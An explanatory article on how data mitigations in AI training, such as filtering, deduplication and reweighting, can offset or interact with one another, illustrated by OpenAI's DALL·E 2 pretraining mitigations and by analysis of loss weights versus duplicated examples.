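# How data mitigations in AI training can undo one another

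## What are data mitigations, and what does it mean for one to undo another?

A data mitigation is a change that developers make to an AI model's training data, or to how much each example counts, to reduce a harm such as bias, the copying of private text or the spread of dangerous knowledge. Developers usually combine several mitigations in a pipeline, an ordered series of steps that turns raw data into the data a model trains on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers filter out harmful content, remove duplicates and try to improve the representation of different topics and sources. Developers tend to test each step by itself, but a step that passes its test can still weaken another when the two run together, as OpenAI found with its image generator DALL·E 2.

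### How a model comes to reflect its data

Many data mitigations act on pretraining, the stage in which a model trains on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. A language model's only task during pretraining is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. After each prediction, the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. The program then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss.

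In an invented example, ten training sentences begin "The nurse picked up", and nine continue with "her" and one with "his". If the model gives "her" a probability of p and "his" a probability of 1 − p, its average loss is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p). The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.47 at p = 0.99, where the model is heavily penalized for the single "his". The minimum is 0.33, at p = 0.9, which is the share of "her" in the data.

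More generally, next-token training pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the standard derivation, in which minimizing cross-entropy amounts to minimizing the distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of the data. Real models only approach an exact match. The result also applies less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs, because rewarded outputs gain probability however rare they were in the data. In the paper's experiments on the small language model Qwen3-4B, a further round of ordinary next-token training cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, which fits the theory.

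Developers can therefore adjust frequency, and the useful quantity to adjust is an example's exposure. Exposure is the number of copies of the example in the data, times its loss weight, times the number of passes training makes over the data. In the nurse example, multiplying the loss on the one "his" sentence by nine moves the minimum from 0.9 to 0.5.

### The main mitigations

Filtering removes examples that a rule or classifier marks as harmful or low in quality. A developer might delete every page from a list of pornographic sites so that the model has less of that material to imitate. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open dataset, used keyword blocklists to remove obscene text and dropped English Wikipedia biographies of living people to limit how many facts about them a model would memorize. Filters can remove most of the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language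 models, reports that rules against spam, adult content, odd lengths and non-English text reduced the models' web data from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

Deduplication removes all but one of a group of identical or very similar examples. As a mitigation, it is used mainly to reduce memorization, though it also saves computing time. In the simplest kind, exact deduplication, a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and deletes all but one of the texts that share a fingerprint, such as copies of a press release that fifty sites posted word for word. This step alone removed 67% of the Olmo 3 web data that remained after filtering.

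Exact matching misses pages that differ in a detail. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found pairs of airline advertisements that were the same apart from the cities and dates. Near-duplicate removal catches these by breaking each document into short overlapping runs of tokens and dividing the number of runs that two documents share by the number of distinct runs in both together. Comparing every pair among billions of documents is impractical, so developers use MinHash, which estimates this share from a small sample of fingerprints. The settings determine which pairs count as near-duplicates. With those of Lee and colleagues, a pair with a share s becomes a candidate with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is over 99% for pairs that share 80% of their runs, about 30% for those that share 70%, and practically zero for those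 that share 50%.

Deduplication by meaning goes further and would drop one of two differently worded accounts of the same football match. The program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and removes texts whose embeddings are close to another's. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for post-training data, offers all three kinds of deduplication. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that deduplication by meaning reduces memorization more than exact matching does.

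Upweighting multiplies an example's training loss by a number above one, so that the example influences the model more. A developer worried about stereotypes might triple the loss on texts about male nurses. Upsampling is meant to have the same effect by showing the example to the model more often, for instance by including three copies of each text in the data. Developers also upsample high-quality text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a schedule that repeats the best English web pages up to about twice. Across the whole training mixture, 13.7 trillion unique tokens became 23.8 trillion training tokens.

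Some methods fall between these categories. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a "soft" deduplication that avoids losing information by keeping repeated texts and adjusting their weight.

Debiasing is an aim more than a technique, and a developer can pursue it by filtering data, weighting it, or adding text about a group that the data neglects. The aim is to reduce social bias. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal results for them, that stems from long-standing imbalances of power. One common measure compares a statistic, such as the model's accuracy, between two groups and checks whether the difference is below a chosen limit. The survey also warns that a "debiased" model is one to which someone has applied a debiasing technique, whether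 or not the technique worked.

### Memorization and membership inference

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training example. What counts as reproducing depends on the test, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects about ten definitions. Under discoverable memorization, a text counts as memorized if the model continues it word for word when given its opening. Extractable memorization is closer to a real attack, because the text counts only if an attacker without access to the training data could find a prompt that produces it. Approximate memorization also counts near-copies, up to a chosen number of edits.

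Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. This can do harm even if the model never repeats the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the data also learns that person's diagnosis. The basic attack measures the model's loss on the record and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. Predictable text has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it, so better attacks subtract the loss that a second model assigns to the same record.

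Repetition in training data strongly increases memorization. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web text whose makers had already removed some duplicates. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on C4 with and without thorough deduplication, then generated 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt. They counted a token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token run that appeared verbatim in the training data. After one pass over the data, 1.9% of the original model's tokens were memorized, against less than 0.2% after removing either exact repeated substrings or near-duplicates. Deduplication helped less in a later test of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. *AttenMIA* (2026) attacked Pythia, a family of open language models, using the models' internal attention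 signals, and deduplication only marginally reduced the attack's success on text from GitHub and Hacker News. Both findings can hold because a model can stop reproducing a text and still carry traces of having been trained on it. A claim that another step has "undone" deduplication should therefore specify the harm and the test used to measure it.

### Four kinds of conflict

An offset is a side effect of one mitigation that cancels some of another's benefit. It can occur even when both mitigations work as well as they do alone. For example, deduplication reduces a model's exposure to repeated texts, but if upweighting chosen texts makes the model start to memorize them, total copying can return to its original level. Both steps are common in practice. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deduplication "to prevent memorization" and then, in the same paragraph, upsampling "to deliberately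 increase the exposure" of high-value data. This doesn't prove that an offset occurred, which would require measuring memorization before and after the upsampling.

Two mitigations interact when how well one works depends on whether the other is present. Suppose tripling the weight of texts about male nurses halves a stereotype score when a developer trains on raw web pages, but barely changes it when the developer deduplicates the pages first. The weighting has lost its own effect, which is a different problem from weakening another mitigation's effect. Interactions can also be helpful, as when one step makes the next more effective.

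Sometimes a step deletes material that another step needs. Reflection AI measured a case that concerned capability rather than safety. It tested a standard set of text-quality rules, which web pipelines commonly apply near the start, on the mathematics, code and science pages in its finished dataset. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each domain, about 1.8 trillion in all, and no later upsampling could have brought those pages back. Deduplication can also remove useful material. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often recur across documents, so removing repeated passages might strip the credit from a text and leave the content. The Olmo 3 developers accepted that deduplication would also erase the number of copies of each page, which is a weak sign of its quality.

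Finally, the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a good document appears five times in a web crawl and a developer wants the model to see it twice. Deduplicating first leaves one copy, which upsampling then doubles. If the developer upsamples first, the five copies become ten and deduplication then cuts them to one, undoing the upsampling. Olmo 3's developers chose to deduplicate first, and did so aggressively, so that they could then repeat only high-quality documents. A higher loss weight may survive deduplication where extra copies would not, because deduplication compares only the texts.

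Offset and interaction are patterns in the measurements, and deletion and order are possible causes of those patterns, so one case can easily fit a term from each pair. For example, if a filter deletes most texts about male nurses, a later weighting step has little to weight, and the developer would see an interaction in the measurements.

In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) present the closest published scheme. They studied defences for security, privacy and fairness in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and named two causes of conflict. A later defence may override changes that an earlier one made, or it may suppress something the earlier one relies on. For example, some owners mark a model by teaching it a hidden response to a secret pattern, and later training the model to resist manipulated inputs suppresses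 that response. From these two causes they built a checklist to predict whether a pair of defences would work together. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to pairs that work and pairs that fail, was 90% on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% on 30 new ones. The simpler rule that defences are compatible if they act at different stages of training scored 40% and 36%, so separating mitigations by stage does not reliably prevent conflicts. The checklist covers order and deletion well but fits an offset only loosely, because the earlier step's work can remain intact while the harm returns by another route.

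### Measuring two steps together

To measure a conflict between steps A and B, a developer trains four models: one with neither step, one with A only, one with B only and one with both. The developer then measures the same harm, Y, in each. The interaction is

interaction = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

Medical researchers use this formula for trials of two treatments (Walter and Belo, 2023, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*). Epidemiologists call it the interaction contrast (*Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*). It is zero when each step changes Y by the same amount whether or not the other is present.

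The following numbers are invented. Each is the count, out of 10,000 prompts, of cases in which a model reproduces training text.

| | Without upweighting | With upweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Without deduplication | 40 | 70 |
| With deduplication | 10 | 35 |

The interaction is 35 − 10 − 70 + 40 = −5. Alone, deduplication removes 30 cases and upweighting adds 30, so if these effects simply added, the pair would leave 40 cases. The actual count is 35, which is slightly better, so a developer who tested only for an interaction would see nothing to worry about. But adding upweighting to the deduplicated data raises the count from 10 to 35, which brings back 25 of the 30 cases that deduplication removed. If the count with both had been 40, the interaction would have been zero and the benefit of deduplication would have been lost entirely.

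The offset should therefore be measured separately, as the share of A's original benefit that is lost when both mitigations are used: (Y(both) − Y(A only)) / (Y(neither) − Y(A only)). Here that is 25 out of 30, or 83%. Averages also hide the offset. Trials of two treatments usually estimate each treatment's effect by averaging its effects with and without the other. By that method deduplication prevents 32.5 cases, although the model with both mitigations has only five fewer cases than a model with neither.

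The choice of scale also matters because, as Walter and Belo stress, two treatments that don't interact on one scale generally will on another. On a multiplicative scale, the measure is Y(both) × Y(neither) divided by Y(A only) × Y(B only), and a value of 1 means no interaction. The invented counts give 35 × 40 / (10 × 70) = 2. Deduplication works a little better with upweighting when measured by subtraction, since it removes 35 cases instead of 30, but worse when measured by proportion, since it removes half of the cases instead of three quarters. Neither answer is wrong. Subtraction suits a developer who cares how many texts leak, but the developer should choose the scale before seeing the results.

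The interaction of −5 could also be due to chance. If the four counts came from independent sets of prompts, its standard error would be about 12. The rise from 10 to 35 would have a standard error of about 7, so it is clearly distinguishable from zero. Differences between training runs would add more noise to both. Interactions are harder to detect than offsets of this size, and Walter and Belo note that clinical trials are also often too small to detect them.

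Four full training runs are expensive, and each additional step doubles the number, so longer pipelines need other experimental designs. Reflection AI tested each proposed change on a series of smaller models, then periodically combined many changes and trained a larger model with them, partly to discover interactions early. It mainly measured the computing power needed to reach a given loss on held-out text. A combination can do well on that measure even if the model copies more of its training data. Finding out whether the other changes offset deduplication's effect on memorization therefore requires testing memorization in both the combined model and one trained with deduplication alone.

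## What happened when OpenAI combined three mitigations in DALL·E 2?

DALL·E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, generated images from written descriptions. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet and changed that data in three ways to reduce harm. The company filtered out violent and sexual images, weighted some of the remaining images more heavily than others, and removed near-duplicates. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a post from the same year, describes how filtering worsened gender bias and how reweighting reversed much of that effect. It reports no experiment on whether reweighting and deduplication affected each other.

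### How the filters made bias worse

OpenAI trained its own classifiers to find the violent and sexual images. For each category, it wrote a definition, collected a few hundred images that did or didn't fit, and trained a first version. It then improved the classifiers by active learning, in which the current version's results determine which images people label next. Labelers checked images the classifier had flagged, and their labels trained the classifier to stop flagging harmless ones. Because this couldn't reveal the harmful images it was missing, OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labeled data, noted which known harmful images they tended to miss, and had people label similar images from the unlabeled collection.

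No classifier separates harmful images from acceptable ones perfectly, so OpenAI had to choose whether to miss more harmful images or remove more acceptable ones. It set the cut-off to miss as few harmful images as possible, because teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

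To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered model produced almost only images of men.

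OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have flagged harmless images of women more often, because of bias from their training or from how OpenAI defined the categories. OpenAI didn't measure how much each cause contributed. A better classifier would fix only the second problem.

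The filters used only the images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could estimate the filters' effect by comparing how often chosen keywords appeared in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less.

These counts support OpenAI's explanation but don't account for the size of the change in the "a ceo" pictures. If the two words had started out equally common, the share of "woman" among them would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. The filters may have removed some kinds of pictures of women, such as those in business settings, much more often than others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI gives no image counts for "a ceo", so the example is best read as an illustration.

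OpenAI faced a choice between two harms to women. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), drawing on OpenAI's document about DALL·E 2's risks, reported that OpenAI had filtered sexual content partly because it could disproportionately harm women. The filtering then led the model to generate fewer women in general, which Vox called another kind of harm, erasure.

### How reweighting repaired the balance

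OpenAI changed how much each remaining image counted in training to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one. It didn't try to remove the bias already in the original data.

OpenAI's example uses cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 50 photos of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. That leaves 25 cats and 12.5 dogs on average, so two thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Doubling the training loss on each dog photo restores the balance. OpenAI describes this as emulating the effect of repeating each dog photo.

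Real data has no such neat labels, and OpenAI wanted a method that didn't require anyone to list the affected groups. It therefore trained another classifier, on images drawn equally from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, to guess which dataset each image came from. The classifier's estimate gives the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from both sets, this ratio estimates how common that kind of image is in the unfiltered data relative to the filtered data. If the filter removed 5% of all images, a weight of 4 would mean it had removed about three quarters of the images of that kind.

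The formula also reproduces the result for cats and dogs. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered photos and a third of the filtered ones, so their weight is 1.5. Cats make up half of the unfiltered photos and two thirds of the filtered ones, so their weight is 0.75. A dog therefore counts twice as much as a cat, but the average weight across the filtered photos is 1, so the method moves influence from one kind of image to another without increasing the total.

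The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. If it could predict exactly which images the filters would remove, it would give every remaining image the same weight, because each would be equally overrepresented in the smaller filtered set. With 5% of the data removed, that weight would be 0.95, and the balance between men and women wouldn't change. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could distinguish broad categories but not predict confidently whether the filters would remove a particular image. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of an image's features, and took those features from a small version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into embeddings.

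Reweighting can't restore a kind of image that the filters removed completely, because there are no examples left to weight more heavily. If the filters removed nine in ten pictures of women at the beach, reweighting would make the remaining pictures count for more, but the model would still see fewer different women there.

To test the repair, OpenAI first trained the filtered model further with the new weights. On the biased examples it had already found, the model's behavior came much closer to that of the unfiltered model, though OpenAI gives no figures. It then repeated the keyword count, counting each caption in proportion to its image's weight. The drops of 14% and 6% shrank to about 1% and −1%, where the negative figure means a slight increase. OpenAI lists "man" before "woman" but gives the earlier figures in the opposite order, so it is unclear which word rose. The Decoder interpreted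 it as "man" in *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. Either way, both words returned to within about 1% of their original frequency, and most of the other keywords OpenAI checked also moved closer to theirs.

Counting keywords in the captions is a reasonable check because the weights came from the images alone. But the count measures the training data, not the images the model generates, and OpenAI calls it a proxy.

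### How OpenAI removed near-duplicates

Earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which raised questions of copyright and privacy. To find out how often this happened, OpenAI used 50,000 training captions as prompts and ranked the generated images by their similarity to the training image for each caption. Staff inspected the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%.

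Almost all the copied images were simple vector graphics, which are drawings made of plain shapes. OpenAI thought they were easy to memorize because they contain little information. All the copied images also had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, a drawing of a clock at one o'clock might appear alongside the same clock at two and three. OpenAI concluded that removing near-duplicates might stop the copying, and planned to use a neural network to find them.

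Checking every pair of images for duplicates would have required hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. OpenAI instead grouped similar images into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. On a small subset of the data, a single clustering into 1,024 groups found 85% of the duplicate pairs. The other 15% were split between clusters. Clustering a different random sample of the data changes the boundaries, so a pair separated in one clustering may share a cluster in another. OpenAI used five clusterings and searched for duplicates of each image in all five of its clusters, which found 97% of the duplicate pairs on a subset of the data.

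If the clusters were equal in size, this would take about one two-hundredth as many comparisons as the full search. The extra clusterings helped less than they would have if each missed pairs independently, since five independent searches that each missed 15% of pairs would together miss fewer than one pair in 10,000. Evidently, some pairs tend to land in different clusters however the clusters are drawn.

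Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, roughly five times the share the filters had removed. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, since pictures of the same clock showing different times might help a model learn to tell the time. It trained two models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated version. When people compared the models' output, they slightly preferred the model trained on deduplicated data.

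OpenAI then repeated the search for copies with the same kind of test on 50,000 captions, and the new model never reproduced the image paired with the caption. OpenAI also compared each generated image with the entire training set, in case the model had copied a different image, and again found no copies. If those captions are a random sample, finding no copies in 50,000 attempts means, with 95% confidence, that the true copying rate for such prompts is below about 0.006%. This is strong evidence that deduplication worked on the model OpenAI tested, but it is weaker evidence about prompts designed to extract a particular image.

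### Which models OpenAI compared

Each mitigation had its own test, with its own pair of models.

| Step | Models compared | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | GLIDE trained on unfiltered data and GLIDE trained on filtered data | Explicit and graphic images, and demographic bias |
| Reweighting | The filtered model before and after further training with weights, with the unfiltered model as the reference | Output on prompts that had already shown bias |
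| Deduplication | A model trained on the full dataset and one trained on the deduplicated dataset | Which model's images people preferred |
| Deduplication | An earlier model and the model trained on deduplicated data | Copies of training images on 50,000 prompts |

To test reweighting and deduplication together, OpenAI would need to use the four-model design from the previous section, with filtered data throughout, and measure both copying and bias in each model. The post reports no such comparison. It also doesn't specify whether the model in the final search for copies was trained with the weights, so it is unclear whether the result of zero copies applies to the combination.

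OpenAI compares doubling an image's loss to repeating the image, which suggests that the weights could in principle restore some of the exposure that deduplication removed, although weighting an image isn't exactly equivalent to copying it.

The effect is probably small. To return "woman" to its original frequency, captions containing the word would need an average weight of only about 1.10 to 1.16, depending on whether OpenAI counted frequencies as totals or as shares of the dataset. That is far less repetition than among the copied images, which were mostly simple drawings and had many near-duplicates, such as a clock that appeared dozens of times.

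However, a few images could have large weights without raising the average much, and OpenAI doesn't report how the weights were distributed. The largest weights would go to images that resemble what the filters removed, which could include photographs of real people in revealing clothes. Those people would have particular reason to object if a model reproduced the photographs. A random sample of captions would include few from heavily weighted images. If one image in a thousand had a weight of 4 or more, a sample of 50,000 would include about 50 such images, and finding no copies among them would rule out only copying rates above about 6% for that group.

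The number of passes over the data also matters. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper on DALL·E 2, gives enough detail to estimate it for the research version. The part of the model that generates the basic image trained on about 250 million images, in 800,000 steps of 2,048 images each, or about 6.6 passes. On that schedule, an image with a weight of 4 would get the equivalent of about 26 single viewings. The version OpenAI released to users was a different model, trained for longer on a larger dataset, so its figure could be higher or lower. OpenAI had also filtered that larger dataset for aesthetic quality, which could itself affect who appears in the images. The post on mitigations doesn't discuss this filter.

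Deduplication could also have changed the gender balance that the weights restored, if near-duplicates were more common among pictures of one gender than the other. OpenAI reports no keyword counts after deduplication and doesn't specify whether it calculated the weights before or after that step.

None of this is evidence that combining the mitigations made DALL·E 2 copy more images or become more biased. OpenAI may have tested the final model without publishing the results. Outsiders can now do little to find out, because OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and its successor from its programming interface on May 12, 2026, as Notebookcheck reported. Even with access to DALL·E 2, they could have looked for copies, but they would have needed the other three models to work out which data step caused them.

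### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Later in 2022, OpenAI began to address bias without changing the training data. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. An OpenAI spokesperson said in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, in proportions based on the world's population. Users had already noticed the added words. When Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign "that says", without specifying the words, the model drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK".

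Rewriting prompts can improve the pictures users see without changing the model's own tendencies. It also makes the effect of the data steps harder to study from outside, because anyone who counted men and women in DALL·E 2's public output from then on was measuring the combined effect of the data and the rewritten prompts.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes relaxing the broad filters for sexual and violent images and using narrower filters for especially important categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. OpenAI's reasons were that the change left more data to train on and reduced the model's bias against generating women. This addresses the problem earlier than reweighting does. If harmless pictures of women stay in the dataset, other pictures don't need higher weights to replace them, so less reweighting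 is needed and it has less potential to offset deduplication.

It is hard to tell how much the change helped, because the system card doesn't compare models trained with the old and new filters. It also doesn't mention whether OpenAI still reweighted or deduplicated the data. Results for the finished product are mixed. In OpenAI's early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in users' images were mostly white, young and female. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that DALL·E 3 produced men 86% of the time for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", and 61% of the time for prompts about groups. The two tests used different prompts, and ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before they reached DALL·E 3, so neither test isolates the effect of the filters.

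A looser filter may also leave more for later safeguards to catch. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, in response to harmless prompts such as one about a picnic. OpenAI added a classifier that checked each finished image and, if it found a problem, steered the model away from such content on a second attempt. The rate of suggestive images fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI doesn't examine whether the looser filters contributed to the problem.

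OpenAI still filters the training data of its image models. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes filters for data quality, personal information and harmful content, but gives no figures for their side effects and doesn't discuss reweighting or deduplication. OpenAI has published joint tests of safeguards that block requests and images after training. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a check on prompts caught 77.2% of 685 policy-violating images from the standard version of the model, a check on the images themselves caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%. If their misses had been independent, the two would have caught about 97.1%, so they missed the same images slightly more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI could measure this overlap without training another model because it could run both checks on the same images.

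## When does giving an example more weight act like duplicating it?

OpenAI said that doubling an image's loss emulates repeating the image. In one idealized kind of training, the two have exactly the same effect. In ordinary training, they push the model in the same direction on average but can differ in how steadily it learns and how long the effect lasts. The distinction between them matters for memorization because deduplication removes copies but doesn't change loss weights.

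### Why a weight and a copy give the same gradient

A training program computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) increases. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of this adjustment.

Suppose the program uses the entire dataset for every step, a method called full-batch gradient descent. If example i has loss ℓᵢ and loss weight wᵢ, the gradient of the total loss is

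w₁∇ℓ₁ + w₂∇ℓ₂ + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of one example's loss. Give the first example a weight of 3 and it contributes 3∇ℓ₁. Put three copies of it in the data instead, each with a weight of 1, and together they contribute ∇ℓ₁ + ∇ℓ₁ + ∇ℓ₁, which is the same. Every step is then identical, and so is the finished model. Many programs average the losses instead of adding them, which can change the length of every step by a common factor but not its direction.

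Real training uses a small random batch of examples for each step, so giving an example more weight matches duplicating it only on average. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved the general version of this result for groups of examples in *Upsample or Upweight?*. To imitate drawing a group more often, a developer weights it by its new share of the draws divided by its share of the data. A language that makes up 1% of the data would need a weight of 10 to match drawing it 10% of the time.

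### One large step and many small ones

A gradient describes the loss only near the model's current parameters. After a step, the same example has a different gradient, usually a smaller one if the model has started to fit it. Training on copies in separate steps recomputes the gradient each time, whereas a weight multiplies a gradient computed once.

Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, worked this out for linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of an input's features. With squared error as the loss, each ordinary step on an example removes a fixed share of its remaining error. The results below assume that share is 10%.

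| Weight or number of copies | Error left after separate steps on each copy | Error left after one weighted step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 80% |
| 4 | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% |
| 30 | 4% | −200% |

Small weights behave almost exactly like copies. A weight of 30 overshoots, leaving an error twice the original size in the opposite direction. Karampatziakis and Langford proposed an update that treats the weight as a long series of tiny steps, which would leave 5% of the error in the last row and never overshoots. Language models aren't linear, so these figures don't apply to them, but a large weight still has the underlying problem of reusing an outdated gradient.

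A large weight can also drive a model away from a good solution it has found. *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) demonstrates this using a model with one parameter, θ, and a population with two groups. Group 1's loss is lowest at θ = −1 and flat wherever θ is positive. Group 2's loss is lowest at θ = 1 and flat wherever θ is negative. Group 2 makes up 60% of the population, so θ = 1 is the better solution overall, but only 10% of the dataset comes from group 2.

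A developer can correct this by drawing group 2 in 60% of steps, or by leaving the draws alone and giving group 2 a weight of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 and group 1 a weight of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, each step uses one example, and θ is already close to 1. An unweighted step on group 2 halves the distance to 1, and a step on group 1 does nothing, because its loss is flat there. With the extra draws, each step therefore multiplies the average squared distance by

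0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.55

and θ settles at 1. With the weights, group 2 comes up in only 10% of steps, but each of those steps is six times as long. It multiplies the distance by 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, so θ lands on the other side of 1 and twice as far away. The average squared distance changes by a factor of

0.1 × (−2)² + 0.9 × 1² = 1.3

and keeps growing. From a start at 1.1, five draws of group 2 take θ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and finally −2.2. There it falls under the influence of group 1, whose steps are gentle, and it settles at the worse solution.

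Both methods have the same average gradient at every value of θ, so their results differ only because of the variation around that average. A lower learning rate fixes this case. The weighted version is stable at learning rates up to 1/3 and the resampled version up to 2, a sixfold gap that matches the weight. A lower rate is not always enough, though. In another example, with V-shaped losses, the weighted run still left the better solution at a learning rate of 0.12. Larger batches also help, since each step averages over many examples.

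Developers can combine resampling with reweighting. *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization* (An and Ying, 2021) proposes drawing examples with large gradients more often and lowering their weights to compensate. In the paper's illustration, a group that makes up 60% of the population and has gradients five times as steep gets 88% of the draws and a weight of 0.68. Multiplying the two still gives 0.6, the group's share of the population, but the noise is more even.

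Li and colleagues found the same pattern in translation models. They combined 600,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs with at least 40 million pairs for a language with more data, and gave Romanian more influence by either sampling it more often or weighting its loss more heavily. When the other language was Czech, the size of the gradient varied less between batches with extra sampling (variance 0.62) than with weighting (2.25). The models with extra sampling learned faster at every setting, although both methods eventually reached the same loss on held-out text.

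With French as the larger language, heavy sampling sped up learning but also made the models overfit Romanian, meaning they got worse on new sentences as training continued. The heaviest setting drew each Romanian pair about 20 times as often as its share of the data would imply. This suggests that in a training run of fixed length, extra copies may cause memorization sooner than an equivalent weight. Li and colleagues didn't test that, and a model can overfit without being able to reproduce any particular sentence.

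### Clipping, adaptive optimizers and timing

Language-model training usually alters the gradient before each step, which can shrink the effect of an example's weight. Gradient clipping limits the length of a batch's gradient and scales the gradient down if it exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a batch contains one example, whose gradient has length 1. A weight of 4 raises the length to 4, and clipping returns it to 1, so the weight has no effect. Four copies in four separate batches would produce four full steps. In a larger batch, the weighted example keeps its larger share of the step, but clipping shortens every example's contribution.

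Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW also divide each parameter's gradient by a measure of its recent size. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, write out how much one example contributes to an AdamW step. Apart from a factor for momentum, which spreads each gradient over several steps, it is

learning rate × c × ∇ℓ / (√v + ε)

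where c is the clipping factor, v is a running average of squared gradients, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a parameter's gradient is usually about 1 in size, and the newest squared gradient makes up 5% of the running average of squared gradients. An example with a weight of 30 that dominates its batch produces a gradient of 30, which raises the average to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 900 = 46. The optimizer divides the gradient by the square root of this average, 6.8, so the step is 30 / 6.8 = 4.4 times its usual size. Thirty copies in separate batches would instead produce 30 steps of the usual size. This is an extreme case. In a batch of thousands of examples, one example hardly changes the average, so most of its extra weight still takes effect.

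Because an adaptive optimizer divides by √v, an example's weight matters only relative to the other weights. If a developer multiplies every loss in the dataset by 4, v soon becomes 16 times as large, its square root becomes 4 times as large, and the steps return to their original size. But putting four copies of every example in the dataset adds a lot of training, because one pass over the copies amounts to four passes over the original data.

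Copies of an example also usually fall at different points in training, whereas a weighted example has its whole effect at one point in each pass. In July 2025, Xiong and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how the timing of duplicates affects memorization. Three months later, *Hubble* (2025), a suite of open language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, provided some evidence. Its developers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, at different phases of training for six of the models. The models could forget sensitive text that no longer appeared in training.

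Eichin and colleagues offer a possible explanation from the Pythia models. They compared memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training data with rarer ones. Updates from other training text tended to undo what the model had learned of the frequent passages, so the model apparently needed repetition to keep them. Such updates had little average effect on the rare passages. The comparison is only suggestive, because it used 32 passages of each kind and simulated updates at saved checkpoints, but it fits the *Hubble* result. If a model trained on a heavily weighted example only once, it would have much more time to forget it if that happened early in training than if it happened near the end.

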